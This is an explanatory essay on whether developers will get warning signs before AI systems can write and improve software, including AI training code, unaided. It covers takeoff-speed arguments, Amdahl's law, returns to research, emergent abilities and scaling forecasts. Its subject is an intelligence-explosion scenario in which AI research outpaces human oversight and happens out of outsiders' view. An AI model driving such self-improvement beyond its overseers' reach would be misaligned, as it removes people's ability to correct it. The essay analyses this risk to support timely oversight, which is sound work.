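# Will developers get warning signs before AI systems can write and improve software unaided?

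## What the question asks and what would count as a warning

Large language models are programs that have learned to write software, among other things, from very large amounts of text and code. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called "labs", and they use their own models to help build the next ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside these companies, which was not the case even a year ago. People still choose what to build and step in when the work goes wrong. If AI systems stop needing that help, AI development could become much faster and much harder for people to oversee. Many plans for keeping AI safe assume that somebody will notice this coming and have time to respond.

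### From a suggested line to a better AI system

Early coding assistants suggested a line or a short snippet of code but did not run it. A programmer read the suggestion, pasted it into a file and corrected it. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own working habits, dates this stage to roughly 2023 to 2025.

The next step is finishing a specified task. For example, somebody reports that the export button is broken, and an agent finds the fault and repairs it. An agent is a model that acts in steps with tools. It opens files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. It can do this because of a scaffold, the ordinary software around the model that passes its commands to a computer, returns the results, stores notes and keeps the loop going until the task ends. A model that succeeds in a good scaffold can fail at the same task in a poor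 one.

A project that runs for weeks is more demanding. The agent starts with a goal and has to break it into tasks, choose their order, and notice and fix early decisions that were mistakes. Anthropic compares the progression to a career, in which a new employee gets a specified fix, an experienced one gets a problem such as a network that slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

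The last of these is improving the systems that train AI. This is part of AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. AI R&D involves more than programming. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Much of this is still software work. Designing an experiment includes writing and debugging its code, and running a large one means spreading it over many machines and watching for failures.

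Unaided software development means that an AI system plans, writes, tests, repairs and improves software, including the software that trains AI, with no human doing or correcting the work. A person may still state the goal and pay for the computers. Suggesting a line of code never qualifies. Finishing a specified task without correction qualifies only for that task, because a person did the planning by writing the specification. Completing a project of several weeks qualifies for ordinary software if nobody had to fix the plan or the code. An AI system meets the whole definition only when it can do the same for the software that trains AI.

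Real systems fall between these steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so this is still aided development. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents produced. A lab could therefore conceivably have AI write and maintain all its software while people still chose the research questions, which would be unaided software development without fully automated AI R&D.

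### Why AI that improves AI is a special case

An agent that writes better training software helps to produce its own successor, which can then work on the training software in turn, whereas writing better accounting software leaves the agent unchanged. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) would mean AI systems designing and developing their successors entirely on their own.

In the loop Chan and colleagues describe, better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. Older technologies have loops too. For example, better chips run the programs that engineers use to design chips. But a lab can use an improved model almost immediately, while a better chip can't be used until factories can make it, which often takes years. As AI takes over more research tasks, each improvement also speeds up a larger share of the process.

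It is uncertain whether the loop would keep accelerating, and the same paper lists four frictions that could slow it. Ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power and data. Tasks that resist automation can hold up the rest, and some processes, such as training runs that last for months, are slow. Researchers represent the first friction with a quantity called r, the returns to research effort, which compares the growth of AI research labour after full automation with the rising difficulty of further progress. If r is below 1, the difficulty outweighs the growth in labour and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays there. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates above 1 for three subfields of AI research, but these estimates rest on limited data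 and simplified models, and they leave out the other frictions.

Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that two predictions need separate evidence. The first is that AI will soon automate all of AI R&D. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Davidson took findings by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as strong evidence for the first prediction and only moderate evidence for the second.

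The loop also affects how early a warning has to come. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research, and objected that the argument left out an intermediate case, in which AI R&D could speed up substantially before anyone fully automates it. This seems right, and it is a problem for any plan that waits for proof of full automation, because by then there may be less time left than the plan assumed.

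### The assumption and its three parts

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), explicitly assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. If that holds, a lab can test its safety methods on each generation of models and discover its mistakes as they surface. It can also prepare for the abilities that the next few increases in scale might bring and leave more powerful ones for later. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a single leap from chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete would very likely bring some major unforeseen problem.

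Their assumption concerns inputs, and they say explicitly that it does not limit how fast ability can grow over time. Suppose that ability rises by one equal step with every tenfold increase in inputs, and that a lab needs two years for one tenfold increase and then, with AI doing the research, three months for the next. Ability follows a straight line when plotted against inputs on a logarithmic scale, but steepens sharply when plotted against time. A safety team that needs six months to prepare for each step would have plenty of time before the first and too little before the second, even though progress remained continuous.

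For gradual progress to protect anyone, three claims have to be true:

1. The ability grows smoothly.
2. Tests track it.
3. People who can act see the result in time.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. Smooth growth gives little warning if the tests stop measuring it, and even a perfect test doesn't help if nobody uses it.

Most of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. SWE-bench, a standard programming benchmark, gives a model a real open-source project and a real bug report, and the model's repair has to pass the project's own tests. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them or shows an upper limit on their ability. Anthropic notes that this often happens below 100 percent because some of the questions contain errors. Models can then keep improving without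 their scores rising. Claude Opus 4.6 saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the lab then based its verdict on the model primarily on a survey of 16 employees.

A test can also underestimate a model's ability if elicitation is weak. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, scaffolds, computing time or further training. A model that fails a task with a bare scaffold and an hour of computing might pass with a better scaffold and a week of computing. A failed test therefore doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability or nobody has elicited it yet, and testers need to do more work to find out.

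Who sees the result depends largely on internal deployment, a lab's use of a model in its own work, often before or without public release. Labs are the first to use the systems that automate AI R&D, so Chan and colleagues warn that much of this automation could happen without any outsider knowing. A similar gap has already affected the public picture. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that anyone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), two researchers named secrecy itself as a milestone to watch for, reached when companies begin keeping their best models to themselves for a competitive edge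 in research.

### Four conditions for a warning sign

A warning sign is an observation that gives people enough reason to expect an ability, and enough time before it arrives, to act. Its lead time is the time between the sign and when the ability arrives. To be useful, the sign has to be early, specific, visible to someone who can act, and believed. In each of the invented cases below, the observation is true but fails one of these conditions.

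Suppose a lab tests whether its new model can improve training code unaided, and the model passes. The safety team has the result and nobody doubts it, but it isn't an early warning because the model has been rewriting the lab's training code since the previous month.

A sign can be accurate but not specific enough to guide preparation. Suppose an adviser tells a minister, correctly, that AI will be much more capable in two years. The minister believes it and has money to spend, but cannot tell whether to prepare for automated programming, better medical advice or something else.

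An engineer notices that an unreleased agent has finished a three-week project without help, and concludes that it will manage the lab's training software by spring. The engineer says so in a team chat and colleagues agree, but neither the lab's leadership nor any regulator reads the chat, so the sign is not visible to anyone who can act on it.

Finally, an outside group publishes a forecast that correctly predicts, six months ahead, which ability will appear and in which month. The lab's board reads the forecast but doesn't believe it, because two earlier forecasts were wrong, and moves on to the next agenda item.

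How early a warning must come depends on the response it calls for. A lab can restrict access to a model quickly, but legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, as Chan and colleagues stress. An observation that gives a lab enough time to act may therefore come too late for a legislature.

The conditions are also hard to meet together, because early signs tend to be vague and easy to dismiss, while convincing ones tend to come late. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which work on protections has to begin before there is clear evidence of the abilities that make them necessary. In the interviews with AI researchers, coding ability was the most concrete near-term sign, and several participants pointed to the growing length of the tasks that models can finish. One said that 10,000 lines of entirely correct code would be a telling sign, since with that "you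 can rewrite most of PyTorch", a software library that researchers use to build and train AI models. This sign is specific, but it is so close to the ability itself that it would leave little lead time.

The most informative evidence is also commercially valuable, which gives developers a reason not to publish it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave outside assessors access to extensive internal data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers in government don't see most of the reasons for them and have to decide how far to trust METR.

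Many people distrust what AI labs say about AI's power, partly for good reason, since labs sell AI and such talk can serve them. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who wrote that the big AI companies were all boarding a "hype train" over recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz complains instead that many well-informed observers were surprised when METR's assessment agreed with what people inside the labs had been saying for some time, that progress was speeding up. Mowshowitz had expected the result and is perhaps a little hard on those who had not. Still, the episode shows that a public and fairly accurate warning can fail to persuade even specialists.

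### The position in December 2026

Agents at the leading labs now routinely finish specified tasks and, with people stepping in along the way, take on work that would occupy a skilled person for days. They are weaker where success can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's assessment also found that AI progress at Anthropic had sped up markedly, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. Days later, Anthropic declared that it had met one of its capability thresholds, the levels of ability or progress that a lab has said in advance would call for stronger safeguards. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on its overall rate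 of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

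## Arguments that the capability will arrive gradually or suddenly

Long before language models could write useful programs, researchers were arguing about whether powerful AI would arrive gradually or suddenly. They call this subject "takeoff speed". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Most of their arguments concern AI in general, so they need some adjustment to apply to unaided software development.

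### A weaker version comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for gradual arrival in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He argued that somebody will build a very powerful AI system before anybody builds an incredibly powerful one. If an ability is worth a lot of money, a slightly worse version is also valuable, and many people will be trying to sell it. These weaker versions should therefore change the world too much for anyone to miss them before the full ability arrives.

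Christiano, who expects a gradual takeoff, made the testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, far above the world economy's usual few percent. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance.

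The common name for this view, "slow takeoff", is misleading because Christiano expected the whole transition to take only a few years. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, from the same blog, compares the transition to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In Tom Davidson's model, which the essay discusses, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. It becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

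The usual counterexample to gradual progress is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains have much the same design, but only humans build nuclear power stations, so a small change in design can apparently make an enormous difference to what a mind can do. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, and that a trait that isn't being optimised can change abruptly as a by-product of other changes. AI developers do optimise for usefulness, so it should rise more steadily.

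Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for decades, thought this showed only that AI development differs from evolution, not that it will be smooth. He also objected that Christiano's premise can be true without helping anyone. For example, a nuclear reactor that almost sustained a chain reaction existed before the first one that did, but only about an hour earlier.

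For software, Christiano's premise has held so far. Programmers paid for assistants that suggested a line at a time, and these were in wide use before agents that could finish specified tasks arrived and found paying users too. The premise is less certain for the last step, from an agent that needs an occasional correction to one that needs none. Somebody has to read all of a project if it might contain one serious mistake, so an agent that needs only occasional correction may save much less labour than one would expect from its error rate.

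World output is also a poor measure of this ability. A lab can put an agent to work on its training software within days, while the rest of the economy may take years to adopt it. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep output close to its old trend until very late. Evidence against Christiano's argument would therefore have to come from the AI products themselves. If a lab went from agents that fail at week-long projects to agents that develop software unaided, with no useful system in between, his argument would be wrong for software.

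### How often past technologies jumped

Past inventions give a rough idea of how often technology skips intermediate steps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) measured the size of jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, suppose a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. If an invention takes it to 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five, so the invention came 95 years early.

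The group examined 38 trends, such as the length of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 of at least a hundred. Many of these came from patchy data, and only ten events caused a jump of at least a hundred years that clearly broke a well-established trend. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained such a jump at some point. The group treats this figure as something like an upper bound because it chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* compares the figure with a separate count, in which 12 of 50 technologies had "big" discontinuities. If a third of those 12 would pass the group's stricter test, the share falls to 8 percent.

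The explanations for the ten events are more useful here than the counts. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not compete for the Atlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The first intercontinental missile broke the record for a similar reason. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so any missile that got across was bound to be far faster than aircraft. Grace points out that someone following rocket speeds could have predicted this.

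Unaided software development has a threshold, because a project counts only if the agent finishes it without any correction. Agents could improve steadily at planning, coding and debugging but still finish almost no large projects unaided, because one unreliable step spoils each attempt. Once that step becomes reliable, the number of unaided projects rises sharply. Developers might anticipate this rise if they recorded how often people had to step in, and for what, but not if they counted only unaided projects.

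Nuclear weapons are an example of a sudden advance. After about a thousand years of development, chemical explosives were roughly twice as powerful as TNT by weight, while the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The bombs used a newly discovered source of energy, which nobody could have predicted from trends in chemical explosives. An equally new method of training AI would be just as hard to predict from the past progress of existing methods.

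AI Impacts looked at two trends in AI, chess ratings and image recognition, and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress in either. This is only mildly reassuring because ten years is a very coarse threshold for AI. A sudden leap from the coding assistants of 2023 to the agents of 2026 would have counted as smooth progress in this survey, since only three years separate them.

The size of a jump also depends on the expected trend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if the growth rate was itself rising, which fits the earlier ships better. Forecasters who assume a constant growth rate when the rate is rising will keep being surprised.

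A jump may be a sign that faster progress will follow. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, people who see AI leap ahead should expect faster progress afterwards and shouldn't count on a return to the normal pace to give them time to recover.

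### Signs that do not produce agreement

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" is about how people respond to evidence, and its argument would apply even if AI improved smoothly. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can. The essay starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

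Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look frightened over nothing, and everyone takes other people's calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects AI to produce plenty of warning signs but none that will work as an alarm, because people can dispute what any given achievement means. For example, when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, many people concluded that chess was easier than they had thought.

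Yudkowsky adds that experts tend to judge how far off a technology is by how hard it feels with their current tools, and it keeps feeling hard until shortly before somebody succeeds. In 1901, Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. Outsiders with average knowledge are also badly placed to judge when a technology will arrive, because that depends on the most advanced team. They are even worse placed when labs use their best models internally before releasing them.

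Grace (2021) replied that alarms of this kind are rare for any danger, including fire. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting among passive actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was ringing. Groups more often escape danger gradually, as evidence accumulates, a few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early, and others join them. Grace agrees that fear of embarrassment slows this down, perhaps too much. But Yudkowsky expects people to remain about equally uncertain until very near the end, while Grace expects the evidence and the discussion to develop before then.

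It is hard to say what would refute Yudkowsky's essay, since almost any disagreement among experts seems to confirm it. A fair test would be whether some observation leads rival labs and governments to take precautions together that require sacrifices, while they still have months to act. The evidence on expert agreement, at least, favours Yudkowsky. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes some observers who take AI's growing role in research as evidence that full automation is coming, and others who consider it an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) likewise found, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data,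 often reach very different conclusions.

People may not need to agree at the time, however, if they commit themselves beforehand. Sarma and colleagues at the research organisation RAND suggest concrete triggers for governments to rethink their plans, such as AI autonomously completing software projects of several weeks, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. An official who has accepted such a trigger doesn't have to win the whole argument again when it is met. Somebody still has to measure and report the automated share, and the trigger has to be met early enough for governments to respond.

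### Why steady automation can produce a late surge

Whether half is early enough depends on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering which says that the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. Suppose a project takes 100 days of sequential work, and AI takes over a share s of it and does that share in negligible time. People still have to do the remaining share, 1 − s, so the project moves 1/(1 − s) times as fast.

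The right-hand column below is for the case where the automated work still takes a tenth as long as before, rather than no time, for instance because agents have to wait for experiments.

| Share automated | Days of human work left out of 100 | Speed-up if automated work takes no time | Speed-up if it takes a tenth of its former time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2x | 1.8x |
| 80% | 20 | 5x | 3.6x |
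| 90% | 10 | 10x | 5.3x |
| 95% | 5 | 20x | 6.9x |
| 99% | 1 | 100x | 9.2x |

If the automated share rises by a steady two percentage points a month, going from 50 to 80 percent takes 15 months and raises the speed of research from 2x to 5x. Going from 95 to 99 percent takes two months and raises it from 20x to 100x. To anyone watching only output, this would look like a sudden jump, even though automation rose steadily. A government that acts at 50 percent has almost two years before research runs at 20 times its old speed. If it waits until research is five times as fast, it has seven and a half months.

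The surge depends heavily on the assumption that automated work takes almost no time. If it takes a tenth as long as before, the overall speed can never exceed ten times the old speed, and the last few percentage points of automation add little. Experiments, training runs and checking results all take time, so the right-hand column is probably closer to what a lab would experience, at least at first.

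The share used in the formula must also be a share of all working time, which is harder to measure than a share of code. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI's share of approved code passed 80 percent by May 2026, while the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision was 26 percent in August. The formula gives a fivefold speed-up for the first figure and a 1.35-fold speed-up for the second. The second figure is closer to what the formula requires, since writing code is only part of the work.

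Amdahl's law can also support the case against any surge, if some of the work can never be automated. In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), the limiting part is whatever is new about a task, which remains after AI has taken over the routine parts. If a tenth of research is always new in this sense, AI can speed up research at most tenfold, however good it becomes at everything else. The economists Jones and Tonetti reach a related result in a model of the US economy, where automation accelerates growth, but "remarkably slow[ly]", because tasks that improve slowly hold back the rest. An AI lab has fewer physical tasks than a national economy, so slow-improving tasks may hold it back for less time. But that is a guess, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate.

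The human share of research tasks could also keep shrinking without ever disappearing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research this way, with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. Its capability elasticity is the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks falls when the level of AI technology rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the human share. By Amdahl's law, cutting that share from 20 to 10 and then to 5 percent would raise the ceiling on research speed from 5x to 10x and then to 20x. Research could therefore become very fast before AI had fully automated it.

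*Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a forum exchange, discusses the "superhuman coder" milestone in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. To reach it, a system must outdo all research engineers at every pure engineering task, including the one that would otherwise hold up the work. Unaided software development is a similar milestone, because it also depends on the task the system does worst. If the late-surge argument is right, a lab will reach unaided development only after much of the acceleration has happened, which supports METR's objection to waiting for full automation.

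### What the feedback loop adds

Amdahl's law treats AI as a tool of fixed quality, so it leaves out the feedback loop. Chan and colleagues estimate that the computing power of one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Whether such a workforce would keep speeding up depends on r, the returns to research effort, which they derive from a standard equation in the economics of innovation:

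dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the rate at which quality improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional labour helps, and β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. After full automation, software that is twice as good amounts to twice as many researchers on the same computers, so E grows in proportion to A. The equation then makes the percentage growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, which is the same as r = λ/β being above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate.

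Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill, who studied historical data on three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the average values of λ and β are 1.40 and 1.01. With these averages, each doubling of software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. At the recent pace of improvement, the first doubling would take 4.5 months and the ninth about two weeks. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

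These estimates are uncertain. The 90 percent ranges for r are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with progress that fades. The estimates also come from years in which computing power was growing quickly, and some of the gains attributed to researchers may have required the bigger computers, in which case r is too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by the number of authors on published papers, which could bias the result either way.

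Chan and colleagues also weigh the frictions that r leaves out:

- **Computing power** may be the most serious. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available imply that software improvements alone cannot produce an explosion. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and nobody knows how far that will take them.
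- **Data** from the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. This should hurt software less than biology, say, because a model can write a program, run it and learn from whether it worked.
- **Tasks that resist automation** may not be decisive. One model, by Davidson and others, finds that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome them.
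- **Slow processes** would matter early. In the 17-month calculation the third doubling already takes only 2.6 months, less than the three months or more that a training run can last. From then on, most gains would have to come from improving existing models or from much shorter training runs, and it is unclear how far either can go.

The calculation's main limitation for estimating lead time is that it starts when AI has already automated all of the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise examines what would follow once AI can handle the entire development cycle. With a precise value of r, a government could estimate how little time might be left after that point, but not when it will arrive. A lab that noticed full automation on the first day and took six months to respond would by then be well into the second doubling.

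Chan and colleagues think that automation has not yet sped up research enough to start an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. To find out, they want labs to report how they divide their research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI that does research. If progress stayed flat while AI labour multiplied and the supply of chips held steady, that would be strong evidence against a software-only explosion. Forecasters in a pilot study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave an 18 percent chance that six years of progress would soon be compressed into two, even assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

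## Experiments on predicting jumps in ability from smaller models

Training a leading model is expensive, so labs first train much smaller versions to find out what to expect. If ability grows smoothly with size, labs should be able to predict the large model's abilities from the small versions and so get a warning before they start training it. How well this works depends on what they try to predict.

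Loss is the easiest measure to predict. It measures how badly a model guesses the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. During pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, loss falls along a regular curve as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Researchers call these curves scaling laws, and some have held over a more than ten-million-fold increase in computing power. But a safety team can't tell from the loss alone whether a model will be able to repair a program.

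### Abilities that appeared suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computing power. Scores then rose sharply at the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose sharply only at about five times as much computing power, so someone who knew the threshold for one family would still have misjudged it for the other.

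Experts could also mistake a model that is too small for one with the wrong design. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google later scored above chance by training PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about ten times as much computation.

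### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo traced many of these jumps to how researchers scored the answers (*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*). In the arithmetic test, an answer with one wrong digit earned nothing. A model could get steadily better at individual digits while its score stayed near zero, because it rarely got all of them right. More than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

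Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 models' answers to four-digit additions by counting wrong digits instead of marking each whole answer right or wrong. Performance then improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. They also kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, and found that small models that had appeared to score zero were slightly better than chance. They then produced artificial "emergence" in image models, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

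The same arithmetic applies to a software task. Suppose a task has 50 steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The agent then finishes the task with probability p⁵⁰.

| Chance of getting a step right (p) | Mistakes per 100 steps | Chance of finishing all 50 steps (p⁵⁰) | Minus the natural logarithm of p⁵⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.5% | 5.3 |
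| 0.95 | 5 | 7.7% | 2.6 |
| 0.98 | 2 | 36% | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 61% | 0.5 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the agent's success rate on each step rises by nine percentage points, and the number of tasks it finishes rises more than a hundredfold. If testers gave the agent in the top row 50 such tasks, it would have a 77 percent chance of finishing none, and they might well conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

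This makes a sudden change inside the model less likely, but the practical problem remains because users need the whole task done. If 49 of the 50 steps in a database migration are correct and the other deletes the customer records, the migration has failed. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* was therefore too reassuring when it suggested that people could perhaps put the worry about unpredictable new abilities "to bed".

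If a team finds that p, the chance of completing each step correctly, has risen from 0.90 to 0.95, it can calculate how the success rate on whole tasks will change if the trend continues. Steps are harder to measure in software than in addition, because two agents may take quite different routes to the same program, and a bad decision may look fine until much later.

The steps also aren't independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence doesn't hold even for the digits of a sum, and an agent can notice a failed test and repair its mistake. Suppose an agent gets 90 percent of steps right at the first attempt and learns to catch and fix half of its errors. It now matches the agent in the second row, finishing 7.7 percent of tasks instead of 0.5 percent. Testers who tracked only first attempts would miss this improvement. Mistakes can also spread, for instance when an agent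 misreads the goal and then builds 40 steps on the misreading.

### Jumps that remain under finer scoring

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that larger models assigned steadily higher probability to the right answers even while their scores stayed flat, but they could not predict from this at what size the scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that some jumps occurred on tasks where the model only had to pick an answer from a list, so small errors adding up over a long answer could not explain those jumps.

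In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested copies of models saved partway through training on two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. They measured accuracy, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which penalises a model according to how far its probabilities are from the truth. On all three measures, performance improved markedly only once the loss had fallen below a threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, but they used different tasks and models. Finer scoring removes some jumps but not others, and nobody has a rule for predicting whether a new ability's jump will remain.

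More recent work suggests that chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. Zhao and colleagues found that, on many tasks, some models succeed reliably and others fail entirely even when they differ only in the random numbers with which training starts. The proportion that succeed grows with model size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) builds on this finding by examining ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly during a run, when the model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to for that task.

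This could explain how average performance can rise smoothly while individual models jump suddenly. If three training runs in ten acquire an ability at one size and seven in ten at the next size up, the average rises gradually, even though each model either has the ability or doesn't. A lab usually trains its largest model only once, so even a perfect law for the average would give only the odds that this model has the ability. However, the largest model in these experiments had less than 1 percent of GPT-3's parameters, and it is unclear whether chance affects the abilities of today's coding agents as much.

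### How far ahead small models can predict

The best-known successful forecast concerns code. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write short Python functions. The forecast was based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and OpenAI recorded the predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The company also predicted GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code, from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

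For HumanEval, OpenAI did not extend the pass rate itself. It used this relationship:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

C is the computing power used in training, and α and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the small models. In the right-hand column of the table above, the logarithmic figure roughly halves whenever the error rate halves, while the chance of finishing the task rises from 0.5 to 61 percent. The logarithm therefore gives researchers a regular curve that they can extend.

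The forecast was accurate for most of the problems, which OpenAI had sorted into six groups by difficulty. But it left out the 15 hardest, because nobody can estimate a pass rate too close to zero. The method required every small model to solve every included problem at least once in a large number of attempts, so it predicts how quickly occasional successes will become regular ones. A lab can't use it to predict when models will first do something that none of them has done before, which is where a warning would be most valuable.

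OpenAI also reported an ability that remains hard to predict. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time and ignore the outcome. Earlier models got worse at it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending the earlier curve would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

Sampling more answers can help measure low pass rates. Hu and colleagues introduced a method called PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, which keeps sampling answers from a model until one is correct. This distinguishes a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts from one that never succeeds, and it revealed improvements in small models that ordinary tests miss. But measuring such a low rate takes around 100,000 attempts per problem, which is feasible for a ten-line function but not for a project that takes an agent a day.

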